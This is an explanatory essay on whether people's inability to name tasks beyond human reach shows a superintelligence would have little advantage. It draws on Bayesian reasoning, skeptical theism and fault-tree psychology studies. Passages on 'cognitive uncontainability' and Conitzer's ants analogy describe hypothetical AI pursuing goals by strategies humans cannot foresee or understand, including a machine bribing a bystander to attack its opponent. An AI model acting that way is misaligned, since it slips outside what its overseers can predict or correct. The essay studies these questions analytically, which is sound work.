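# Does the absence of examples show that a much smarter mind could do little that humans cannot?

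## What does the argument claim, and what counts as out of reach?

The argument from missing examples is that, since nobody can name a task that a far more intelligent mind could do and humans never could, no such task exists. It comes up mostly in discussions of superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. People who expect such a mind often suggest that it would compare to humans as humans do to chimpanzees, or even to ants. A sceptic may reasonably ask what, concretely, it could do.

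In a typical exchange, a sceptic asks someone to name one thing that a much smarter mind could do and people could not. The other person suggests curing ageing, and the sceptic replies that biologists may well find a cure in a century or two. The other person suggests beating every human at chess, and the sceptic points out that people wrote the programs that already do that. When the other person suggests travelling faster than light, the sceptic replies that, as far as anyone knows, physics forbids it, so the smarter mind could not do it either. After a few rounds, the other person runs out of suggestions. The sceptic concludes that there was never anything to name, while the other person concludes that a human could not be expected to name it.

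In steps, the sceptic's reasoning is:

1. If a much more intelligent mind could do some tasks that humans never could, people who thought hard about it would be able to name at least one.
2. People have thought hard about it, and nobody can name one.
3. So there are no such tasks.
4. So the advantage of a much more intelligent mind would come down to doing the same things faster or more cheaply.

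The two premises imply that there are no such tasks, so anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject one of the premises. The usual reply rejects the premise that people could name such tasks if they existed. A less capable mind would fail to name them whether or not they existed, so its failure is not evidence either way.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, give perhaps the clearest published form of this reply. Humans feel that their intelligence is general, they write, "because we can't perceive our blind spots". The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, had already made the point on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete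 BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". LeCun thinks that people would stay in charge even of machines far more capable than themselves, so the reply is not confined to one side of the debate about AI risk.

Goldfeder and colleagues also dispute the other premise by naming examples. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only for a human, not objectively. They also note that many animals can echolocate, while humans do it poorly or not at all. Naming these examples is in slight tension with the claim that people cannot see their own blind spots, but in both cases something other than a human had already displayed the ability.

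People only had to notice the examples in bats and computers. The reply still applies to any ability that nothing on Earth has yet shown.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

If the reply works, it supports a modest conclusion, that the missing examples do not rule out a capability gap. A capability gap is a set of tasks that one mind can do and another cannot, under stated limits of time, tools and help. People often go further and conclude that the gap is large, but this does not follow. Similarly, if a man who has lost his sense of smell notices no gas in his kitchen, he has no reason to conclude either that the pipes are sound or that they are leaking.

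The strong conclusion needs its own evidence, and its better-known defenders offer some. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They start from the claim that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, and can copy themselves and trade experiences. Their argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can think of an example.

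The better arguments against a large gap are also about the tasks themselves, and they don't depend on whether anyone can name examples. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that AI could "blow past" humans, as it does in chess, in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They argue that chance limits how well anyone can do at many tasks, and that people are already near that limit. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are so easy that they leave little room to outperform humans.

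### Naming a goal and naming a method

The sceptic can fairly ask for examples of tasks beyond human reach, because naming a goal is much easier than naming a method. Someone can ask for a proof of a theorem with no idea how to begin one. For example, human researchers stated the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones, but could not prove it. In 2026 an AI system produced a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists this proof among its examples of what costly AI runs have been used for.

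People can name tasks that they cannot do, but not goals that depend on a concept they lack. A small child can want the cake on the top shelf without knowing how to get it, but cannot want a lower mortgage rate. If some of the tasks open to a much smarter mind depend on concepts that people lack, no list people make will contain them.

The word "never" causes a separate difficulty. If someone offers a famous unsolved problem as an example, the sceptic can answer that people may solve it one day. Nobody can show otherwise, because that would require surveying every idea humans might yet have. People can therefore name plenty of candidates for this sort of task but cannot confirm any of them, and that would be so even if half the candidates really were beyond humans. The premise that nobody can name an example is true only in the sense that nobody can name a confirmed one, which makes it much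 less surprising.

### Three grades of "out of reach"

Some tasks are out of reach only in the sense that no one has done them yet. For example, the last few clues in a half-finished crossword may need only another half hour of work. Both parties to the exchange accept that there are many such tasks.

People may be unable to discover how to do other tasks, but able to understand the method once shown. Similarly, someone could watch a conjuring trick every night for a year without working out where the coin goes, then follow the explanation in a minute. Some other conjuror does work out a real trick, but the claim about a much smarter mind is that no human would ever work out how to do certain tasks.

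Finally, people may be unable to understand a task at all. An everyday example has to come from another species, because people could understand any human example that a person could explain. A dog benefits from a vaccination and may want to feel well, but no explanation will get it to see why the vet stuck a needle in its neck. In the same way, people might be able to name a goal but be unable to understand the method for reaching it, however patiently someone explained it.

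*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) offers a criterion for telling a method that is merely hard to find from one that people could not understand. Understanding a strategy means breaking it into a chain of steps, each simple enough for a human to take in. If no such chain exists, people could check that the strategy had worked and still not know why. The paper's main illustration is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Human experts first dismissed the move as a mistake and later recognised it as decisive.

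Separating checking from understanding is useful, but the illustration seems to support the opposite conclusion. If experts came to see what the move had accomplished, it looks more like the conjuring trick than the vaccination. A move that still baffled experts after years of study would be better evidence, though even then they might just not have found the right explanation yet.

### Which humans?

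The answer to the sceptic also depends on what "humans" means. If it means one person without tools, the premise that nobody can name an example is false. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives three examples: bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators beat people at arithmetic, and chess programs beat them at chess.

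A person with a computer can match it at arithmetic, and can match a chess program by copying its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, want all such comparisons to be between AI and people who can use it. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help, though they grant that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. People do use tools, so the comparison is appealing. But it comes close to settling the matter by definition, because people with the AI can do whatever the AI can do, provided that it helps. A person who depends on a machine's cooperation is in a different position from one who can do the task alone or with a pocket calculator.

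If we widen "humans" again to include all of civilisation over centuries, the gap between what humans and a much smarter mind could do may disappear. Genewein and colleagues notice this problem when they define superintelligence relative to human performance, because people could in principle match a superintelligence on any task by building one and handing it the task. They reject this as against the spirit of the term and set a fixed bar instead. Under their definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It must also be faster, say by a factor of ten or more.

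The numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but the question needs a bar of this kind. If people have unlimited time and tools, the sceptic can answer any example by saying that they would get there eventually. A pocket calculator is enough to refute the sceptic if the comparison is with one unaided person. The dispute is only interesting between these extremes, so anyone who says that humans "never could" do something should say how long they would have and what they could use.

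### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Most later writers start from the definition of superintelligence in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the passage that *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, a superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify because it greatly exceeded humans in only one domain and was useless in the rest.

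*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that they can split up and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, and it need not be faster or better at the things humans already do. Bostrom explains this last form by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals, or between people with and without some mental capacity.

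The sceptic can concede that a mind running a thousand times faster than a person would be far more capable under any ordinary deadline, since it could do in a year what would take the person a thousand years. That gap closes if there is no deadline. A collective's advantage similarly disappears if one imagines enough people who are organised well enough. The argument from missing examples casts doubt only on quality superintelligence, which is also the form for which people would find it hardest to supply examples. The popular version of the exchange imagines a mind three times as intelligent as a human, but usually leaves open which form of superintelligence is meant.

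Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach helps explain why the two people in the exchange so often misunderstand each other. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, since each is good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others and so get the remaining tasks done. The claim that humans are universal learners, able to learn anything that any other mind can learn if they have enough time and external memory, is likewise about what people could eventually do. The person who could not come up with an example was usually thinking of what people can do now, with the minds they have.

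## When is a missing example evidence that nothing is there?

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the missing examples are some evidence against a capability gap. The more likely people would be to miss a gap that really existed, the weaker that evidence is. This answer falls between the sceptic's view that the missing examples show there is no gap and the usual reply that they show nothing either way.

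The rule needs a starting probability for each hypothesis and a likelihood, which is how probable the observation is if that hypothesis is true. Here the observation is that people have looked for an example and found none. If we read the vertical bar as "given", the probability of a gap after the failed search is:

P(gap | none found) = P(none found | gap) × P(gap) ÷ [P(none found | gap) × P(gap) + P(none found | no gap) × P(no gap)]

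We multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by its likelihood, then divide the result for the gap hypothesis by the sum of the results. If there is no gap, there are no genuine examples, so the search is certain to find none and P(none found | no gap) is 1.

People disagree about the other likelihood, the chance of finding no example even if there is a gap. Suppose someone puts that chance at 90% and thinks a gap is as likely as not. Of 200 possible worlds, 100 would then have a gap and 100 would not. The search would fail in all 100 worlds without a gap and in 90 of the worlds with one. Of those 190 worlds, 90 have a gap, so the failure lowers the probability of a gap only from 50% to about 47%. If people would miss a real gap just 20% of the time, the search would fail in 120 worlds, 20 of them with a gap, and the probability would fall to about 17%.

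| Chance of finding no example despite a real gap | Probability of a gap after finding none, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 1% | 1% |

Failing to find examples can lower the probability of a gap between what a much smarter mind could do and what humans can do, by a little or a lot. It cannot by itself raise that probability, because the failure is certain if there is no gap. The usual reply that the failure is no evidence at all goes slightly too far, because that is true only if people would be certain to miss a real gap.

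A failed search does make one narrower belief more likely, the belief that there is a gap people could never spot. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a gap that people would spot 90% of the time, a 25% chance of a gap they could never spot, and a 50% chance of no gap. After a failed search, the probability of the spottable gap falls to about 3%, while that of the unspottable gap rises to about 32%. Someone who already believed in an unspottable gap can truthfully say that the failure supports their belief. But it doesn't help settle their argument with the sceptic, because the probability of no gap has risen in the same proportion, to about 65%.

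### Unseen reasons for evil

Philosophers have studied this kind of inference most closely in a debate about God. In 1979 William Rowe asked readers to consider a fawn that is badly burned in a distant forest fire and takes days to die. Rowe held that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow this only for the sake of some greater good, or to prevent something at least as bad. According to *Foundations of Skeptical Theism* (Wykstra and Perrine 2012), Rowe argues that because we can see no such good, however hard we try, there appears to be none. He infers that there probably is none, and therefore that there is probably no God.

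Stephen Wykstra named this a "noseeum" inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, the name comes from the no-see-um, a biting insect that is normally too small to see. An older version of that entry contrasts the insect with a grizzly bear. If a camper looks around and sees no bear, that is good evidence that there isn't one, but seeing no tiny insects is very weak evidence that there are none.

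In 1984, Wykstra objected that Rowe had no right to say even that there appears to be no reason. Suppose a doctor drops a needle on the floor, picks it up, inspects it carefully, and announces that it appears to be free of viruses. But a contaminated needle would have looked the same. Wykstra generalised the point into a condition he named CORNEA, the Condition of ReasoNable Epistemic Access. People may claim that something appears to be so only if they can reasonably believe that, if it were not so, their situation "would likely be different" in some way they could notice.

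Rowe tended to accept this condition and argued that his own inference met it. *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (Kraay 2007) defends Rowe's first premise but also accepts roughly the same condition. Much of the dispute has therefore been about whether people would see God's reasons if there were any. Wykstra thought they wouldn't, and suggested that God's wisdom exceeds ours roughly as much as an adult's exceeds a one-month-old baby's. Rowe and others replied that a loving parent who could make a suffering child understand would do so. That reply relies on God's love for people, so it doesn't carry over to tasks beyond human reach, which nobody has promised to reveal.

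A chess analogy is closer to the present subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* describes someone who rarely plays chess and cannot see why a master made a particular move. That person would be silly to conclude that the master had no good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example in which a novice knows that a grandmaster is trying to win but doesn't understand how each move helps.

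The analogy works because the novice knows the player is a master. If a stranger made the same baffling move, the novice couldn't tell whether it was brilliant or a blunder. The novice believes the master's move has a reason because the master has a record of winning, and being baffled gives the novice no further reason to believe it. Likewise, people's inability to name tasks beyond their reach is not evidence that a much smarter mind could do far more than they can.

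Alston (1991), in *The Inductive Argument from Evil and the Human Cognitive Condition*, reached a conclusion similar to Wykstra's without using CORNEA. If Alston searches his desk carefully and doesn't find Jones's letter, he can infer that it isn't there. But he knows no quantum mechanics, so he can't infer that a treatise on the subject is sound just because he sees nothing wrong with it. Alston argued that Rowe's position is like the second case. Rowe claims that "there isn't something in a certain territory" when he has only a sketchy idea of what the territory contains and no way to estimate how much of it he has never seen. To be justified, he would have to rule out even the reasons that nobody has thought of yet.

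Alston compared this with science, where nobody can confidently set limits on the ideas people will have in future. By the same reasoning, the sceptic cannot show that people have already thought of every task there is.

Rowe later argued from a sample instead. He reasoned that none of the goods we know of would justify the fawn's suffering, so probably no good would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a gardener who grows many kinds of hot pepper, sees that none of them flowers in early spring, and concludes that no hot pepper does. The conclusion is reasonable if the gardener has grown a representative variety, but not if every plant was a habanero. A sceptic about a capability gap can argue similarly that people have eventually managed most of the tasks they have set themselves, so they would eventually manage the rest. But those are tasks people thought of and considered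 worth attempting, which makes them a poor sample of everything a different mind might do.

### The lottery objection

In 2009 Justin McBrayer objected that CORNEA would rule out much ordinary reasoning. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets has excellent evidence that it will lose. But if the ticket were going to win, everything would look the same to its holder until the draw. McBrayer also described a father who believes his son is asleep at three o'clock because the boy almost always naps from two until four. If the boy happened to be awake today, the father's evidence would be the same. CORNEA seems to imply that neither the ticket holder nor the father has good evidence, which is absurd.

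Wykstra and Perrine replied by restating the principle in terms of probability. They separated CORNEA, which concerns what a person is entitled to claim about some evidence, from a principle they named CORE, which concerns whether the evidence is strong. Under CORE, evidence strongly supports a hypothesis only if the evidence would probably be different if the hypothesis were false.

They use "strong support" to mean enough evidence to take a reasonable person from 50% confidence to near-certainty, which they set at 99%. Weaker evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability without making it believable. If a careless dealer lets a player see that the next card is red, the chance that it is the jack of hearts doubles, but only from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26.

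McBrayer had tested the principle by imagining the possible world most like ours in which the ticket wins. Wykstra and Perrine instead took "would likely be different" to mean that the evidence has a probability below one half, given that the hypothesis is false. This changes the result for the lottery. In McBrayer's more careful version, the ticket holder does not know at first whether there is one ticket or a million, and then learns that there are a million. If the two sizes seemed equally likely beforehand, a winning ticket would almost certainly come from a lottery with a single ticket. Given a win, the chance of learning that there were a million tickets would be only about one in a million, so the evidence easily passes the test.

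Merlussi and Miranda, in *What's wrong with the counterfactual-based objection to CORNEA?*, work through the nap example in a similar way. Suppose the father is initially 50% confident that the boy is asleep, and would have his evidence 99% of the time if the boy were asleep. For the evidence to raise his confidence to 99%, the chance of his having it if the boy were awake must be only about 1%. If that chance were 60%, his confidence would rise only to about 62% by Bayes' rule.

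Merlussi and Miranda still think the reply has a gap, because McBrayer's objection would apply if the probability version of the principle implied his version. Perrine's *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism* argues that there is no such implication, using an urn that holds one crimson, one scarlet, one cream and one blue ball. If I did not draw the crimson ball, the chance that I drew a red one is only a third. But the statement "had I not drawn the crimson ball, I would not have drawn a red one" is false, since I might have drawn the scarlet. Merlussi and Miranda answer that this depends on a disputed theory of what makes such "had I" statements true. On Robert Stalnaker's rival theory, the statement is neither true nor false, so the example would not show that the implication fails. The argument from missing examples does not need such statements, because Bayes' rule uses only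 probabilities.

Matthew Benton, John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs raised a different problem. Suppose the doctor inspects the needle, sees nothing, rolls a three on a die, and cites both facts as evidence that the needle is clean. If the needle is contaminated, the chance of seeing nothing and rolling a three is below one half, so the combined evidence passes the test. Perrine replies that CORNEA only states a condition that strong evidence must meet, so evidence can pass and still be worthless. He adds that the combination is just as likely with a clean needle as with a dirty one, so it cannot be strong evidence for either.

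The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how the two likelihoods compare. If there is no gap, a search for examples is certain to fail, so the comparison depends entirely on how often people would miss a real gap. CORNEA's cut-off of one half is also very lenient. If people would miss a real gap half the time, their failure lowers its probability only from 50% to 33%. To raise someone's confidence that there is no gap from 50% to 99%, people would have to find an example in about 99 of every 100 cases where a gap existed. It is hard to believe that anyone who has tried to list such tasks could claim that success rate.

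Wykstra has moved towards this more graded view. In 1984 he argued that unexplained suffering is no evidence against God at all. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he later called those claims "reckless" and accepted that the evidence "tilts" towards atheism, though not far enough to justify believing it. People who defend the possibility of a capability gap could similarly accept that missing examples are some evidence against it, without giving up much of their position.

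### What protecting a hypothesis costs

If not seeing something is weak evidence against it, people might defend almost any belief this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that someone could refuse to believe that all crows are black because there might be purple crows that we don't know about. But ordinary purple crows would probably have turned up by now, so not seeing any is good evidence against them. Not seeing any is no evidence against purple crows that always avoid people, but hardly anyone would have thought such crows likely to begin with. Similarly, a failed search is no evidence against a capability gap that people could never detect, but that is no reason to have thought the gap likely in the first place.

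CORNEA also fails to block some arguments. *Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA* grants that if we wouldn't expect to know God's reasons, our failure to explain certain evils is not strong evidence against God, but it still finds a flaw in Wykstra's defence. In *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, Perrine and Wykstra accept that their earlier answer to Rowe may not be enough against Paul Draper, who compares how well rival hypotheses predict what people do see.

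Draper imagines two aliens who watch life evolve on Earth. One believes in a good God, and the other believes that nothing behind the universe cares how creatures fare. When the first animals that can feel pain appear, the second alien expects them to flourish and perish in about the same proportions as the plants before them. The first alien has some reason to expect better, so it makes that prediction less confidently. Draper thinks the second alien's predictions would do better at every stage. A believer who insists that God's purposes are beyond us may avoid Rowe's argument, but will struggle to predict anything. *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts* argues that the way such believers have answered arguments like Draper's commits them to agnosticism about God.

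People who expect a capability gap run a similar risk. If they say a smarter mind's abilities are so far beyond ours that we should expect no particular observations, then missing examples cannot count against their view, but no observation can support it either. They would do better to say which tasks, or at least which kinds of task, they expect a more capable mind to do first.

### The no alternatives argument

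A result from the philosophy of science gives the sceptic more support. Physicists cannot yet directly test string theory, which aims to describe all the fundamental forces together. Some defend it by pointing out that nobody has found a satisfactory rival despite decades of trying. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015) that, under certain assumptions, failure to find a rival can count in a theory's favour.

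Their argument depends on the number of satisfactory rivals that exist, which nobody knows. If there are only a few, people are more likely to find none, and the theory is also more likely to be right. A failed search therefore makes it more probable that rivals are few, and so makes the theory more probable. The proof assumes that:

- once we fix the number of rivals, the failed search tells us nothing more about whether the theory is right;
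- the number of rivals is independent of how hard it is to find one;
- having more rivals never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely;
- having more rivals never makes the theory more likely to be right;
- for at least two numbers of rivals that we consider possible, the larger number makes the theory less likely and, at some level of difficulty, makes a failed search less likely.

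The theorem gives the direction of the change in probability but not its size, so it doesn't really contradict Alston, who thought that ignorance of the full range of possibilities is "always crippling" to a negative conclusion. Alston asked when someone may believe that nothing is there, whereas Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger asked when that becomes more probable than it was before.

We can apply the theorem to missing tasks by treating "people could eventually do anything that a smarter mind could" as the theory, and tasks that only a smarter mind could ever do as its rivals. A single such task would refute the theory. As in the simpler calculation above, failing to find one makes it more probable that there are none.

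The assumptions also suggest that the sceptic's case is weakest on how hard it is to find tasks that only a much smarter mind could do. A failed search makes it more probable that there are few such tasks, but it can equally make it more probable that they are hard to find. People who disagreed beforehand about the difficulty will draw different conclusions from the same failure. In physics, they can at least look at how similar searches have gone in the past. Failed searches for faster algorithms may offer comparable evidence about tasks.

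The number of such tasks is probably also related to how hard they are to find. If a smarter mind could do many things that people cannot because it had concepts they lack, the lack of those concepts would also make the tasks hard for people to name. But we might expect a very large gap to include at least a few tasks that are easy to describe. The theorem does not determine which effect is stronger.

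### What would a human observe?

In an online discussion of whether humans are universal learners, one person wrote that there seems to be nothing an intelligent human could not grasp, given enough time, motivation and resources. Another replied, "If there is such a thing, what would a human observe?" This amounts to asking how likely our observations would be if such a thing existed, which we need to know to apply Bayes' rule.

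If a much smarter mind could do something that humans cannot, people would either see it as an unsolved problem, which they might still solve one day, or never think of the goal at all. Neither is a confirmed example, so the chance of finding none is close to 100% even if such abilities are possible. The absence of examples is therefore very weak evidence against them.

The sceptic can get better evidence by replacing "never" with a fixed limit, such as ten years' work by a large team of experts. People could then, in principle, confirm an example by waiting to see whether the experts succeed. If more capable minds attempted the same tasks and still nobody could produce an example, that would be much stronger evidence that none exist.

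The number of people who have tried also matters, but perhaps less than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the argument from evil in which each unexplained case is slight evidence against God and many cases together are strong evidence. Similarly, if each person has a 90% chance of missing a real gap and their attempts are independent, the chance that twenty people all miss it is only about 12%. If all twenty found nothing, the probability of a gap would fall from 50% to about 11%.

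But attempts to name such tasks are unlikely to be independent. If twenty people search a house for a key that is locked in the car, the last nineteen searches add almost nothing to the first. Asking more people, or giving them longer, would help if each has thought about the question for only five minutes, but asking more people is of little use if they all lack the same concepts.

According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Michael Bergmann holds that we cannot tell what the corresponding probability in the debate about evil is, or even narrow it to a range smaller than zero to one. If the same were true of the chance that people would miss a real gap, someone who began 50% confident that a gap exists could end up anywhere from zero to 50% confident after a failed search, but no more confident than they began.

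## Why might a real gap leave people without examples?

Nobody has a confirmed capability gap to test people on, so the evidence about how often they would miss one is indirect. Some of it concerns the gap itself, since people may lack the ideas they would need to describe examples of it. The rest comes mostly from psychology experiments on everyday problems, where the experimenters knew what people had overlooked. This evidence suggests that people would almost always fail to describe how a much smarter mind would do something they could not, though they would be more likely to be able to name what it would do.

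### Predicting a better player

If someone could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, they could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must fail to predict some of its moves. This argument of Yudkowsky's appears in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote much of the material on AI.

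Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof shows only that people cannot predict every decision a smarter mind makes, and Yampolskiy accepts that they may still do better than chance. A club player, for example, can usually guess that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. The proof also assumes that one mind is smarter, so it cannot show how much more that mind could do.

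More importantly, the argument is only about moves. Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew its goal was to win. Likewise, the argument explains why people couldn't say how a much smarter mind would do something, but not why they couldn't say what it would do.

One version of the sceptic's request is impossible to meet. If the sceptic wants the method as well as the goal, in enough detail to be convincing, anyone who supplied the method would show that a human can find it, so the example would no longer count. Similarly, people can't write down a word they don't know, however many such words there are, so their failure to do so doesn't show how many there are. But they can often describe what the word would mean, such as the plastic tip of a shoelace.

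### Strategies that nobody would recognise

Arbital uses the broader term "cognitive uncontainability" for any agent whose possible strategies people cannot all hold in mind, even if the agent is not smarter than they are. A program that is less capable overall might search among options that people find hard to handle, and Arbital suggests that most stories about algorithms surprising their makers are of this kind. A surprising strategy alone therefore does not show that a smarter mind produced it.

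A smarter mind has no such surprises in a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, but Arbital adds that this holds only while the player stays within the game. A machine that got onto the internet might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent, and few people would think to list that as a tic-tac-toe strategy.

Uncontainability is strong when people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they would have no reason to think it would work. They would not know that a vapour gives off heat when a pump squeezes it back into a liquid, which is how the machine carries heat out of the room.

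If people merely fail to think of a strategy, they could still pick it out from a list of suggestions. In the strong case, even a complete list wouldn't help, because they wouldn't recognize the right answer and would reject it. Someone may already have described a working method that everyone else dismissed.

However, the 11th-century reader lacked knowledge, not mental ability. With a few years of schooling, they could have followed the sketch and perhaps repaired the machine. They could also have named the goal, a cool house in a hot summer. People were capable of inventing air conditioning but had not yet done so. The example shows that one missing fact can hide a strategy, but not that some strategies are impossible for people to understand.

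Yampolskiy quotes two arguments from Arbital for expecting strong uncontainability. One is that some subjects, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly understood, and the ways people have found to exploit human psychology so far were often very surprising. The other is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the strategies of people in the 20th, even though they were the same species, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the true laws of the universe.

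However, people know some subjects well enough to set firm limits. For example, chemists can be confident that no mind, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The chance of missing a real gap therefore depends on the subject. If nobody can name a better strategy for tic-tac-toe, that is excellent evidence that there isn't one, but the same failure is much weaker evidence when the task is persuading a crowd.

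### Humans who work for ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that people "could not have dreamed of". He says direct examples are impossible because anyone who offered one would be human. Instead, he uses an analogy in which ants have somehow made humans serve their interests, and he writes short memoirs by those humans.

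In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters that threaten an ant colony. So they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them beside the ants, and kill them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans, but on average the system maximizes their satisfaction. The ants could not have foreseen this, and could not understand what an anteater farm was even if the humans tried to explain. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, in which readers can easily see what went wrong.

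In another memoir, a fungus is killing the ant colonies. The humans have studied infectious disease and identified the fungus, but they are only allowed to take actions that ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the others. They are not allowed to make an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond anything the ants could understand, and many colonies collapse.

The ants are ignorant in different ways in the two stories. An ant that could make lists might write down "stop whatever is killing us" without any idea of a drug, but it could not write down "no anteater farms" because it would have no concept of such a farm.

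Conitzer's analogy can't show that people are in the ants' position, because he assumes they are. He acknowledges that the comparison has flaws but says it suits his purposes, and his conclusions are about what would follow if an AI were to us as we are to ants. The memoirs do illustrate how likely a weaker mind would be to find no examples if the gap were that wide, since ants would find none.

The answer changes if we compare villagers who have no medical training with a surgeon, rather than ants with humans. The villagers could not describe how to remove an appendix, but they could ask the surgeon to stop the pain and afterwards follow a decent explanation. Someone who expects a large gap will find the ant comparison more natural, and someone who expects a small one will prefer the villagers. Neither choice is evidence about how people compare with a much smarter mind. The ant comparison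 is also weaker in one respect, because ants never look for examples, whereas people can at least ask the question and keep lists of problems they have failed to solve.

Conitzer considers the view that a superintelligent AI would not go much further than people, who could still follow it with effort and help. He finds it plausible that language and culture let human understanding keep growing, but doubts that anyone can be confident that nothing important lies beyond it. He tentatively suggests that quantum physics is near the limit, since people still lack a good intuitive grasp of it after a century. This is at least evidence about humans, though physicists can use the theory despite their trouble picturing it.

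### How much people leave out

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the three psychologists had published in 1978. They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. The full version had six named branches, which were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief. A seventh branch covered all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

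Other students saw a version with three of the named branches missing. The instructions told everyone that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities. If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' whole share to "all other problems". The researchers calculated that share from the answers of the 93 students who saw the full tree. They later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

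| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The students in the first group should have added 39 percentage points to "all other problems" to account for the missing branches. They added only about 6 and gave the rest to the causes still shown. The mechanics added about 15 of the 38 points they should have. A second study found the same effect in students, and those who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees*, the original paper, reports that people also judged a branch more important when the diagram split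 it in two.

Later researchers tested whether this happens because people fail to think of the missing causes, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad problem and that unclear branches sometimes made it worse. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully for what was missing.

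These studies are a reason to distrust the feeling that a list is nearly complete. The sceptic relies on a similar feeling when assuming that people would have thought of a task beyond human reach if one existed. Most of the students presumably knew that cars have batteries, but still made too little allowance for them when the diagram left them out. They would hardly do better with causes they had never heard of. However, the fault-tree studies measure how well people allow for gaps in someone else's list, not how often people fail to think of any examples themselves.

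### Making a list from scratch

The psychologist Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma asked people to make their own lists. Their paper *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (1987) describes this work, and Gettys (1983) gives many of the figures in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*. In the best-known task, students suggested ways to relieve the university's parking shortage. They had unlimited time, and the researchers encouraged them to write down every idea, good or bad. Other people then rated the ideas.

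The typical student suggested about eleven ideas, of which two or three were good enough to be serious candidates. The students' pooled list contained 25 ideas of that quality. About two-thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time. Only 7% suggested the highest-rated idea, which was to improve the trolley and bus service.

The students did not realise how much they had missed. In a follow-up study, they typically guessed that only about three good ideas remained, when more than twenty did. Offering up to a dollar for each good idea made little difference. Gettys compared the problem to high blood pressure, a "silent" disease that patients don't notice. He thought the same failure of memory that kept an idea off the list also kept people from noticing it was missing.

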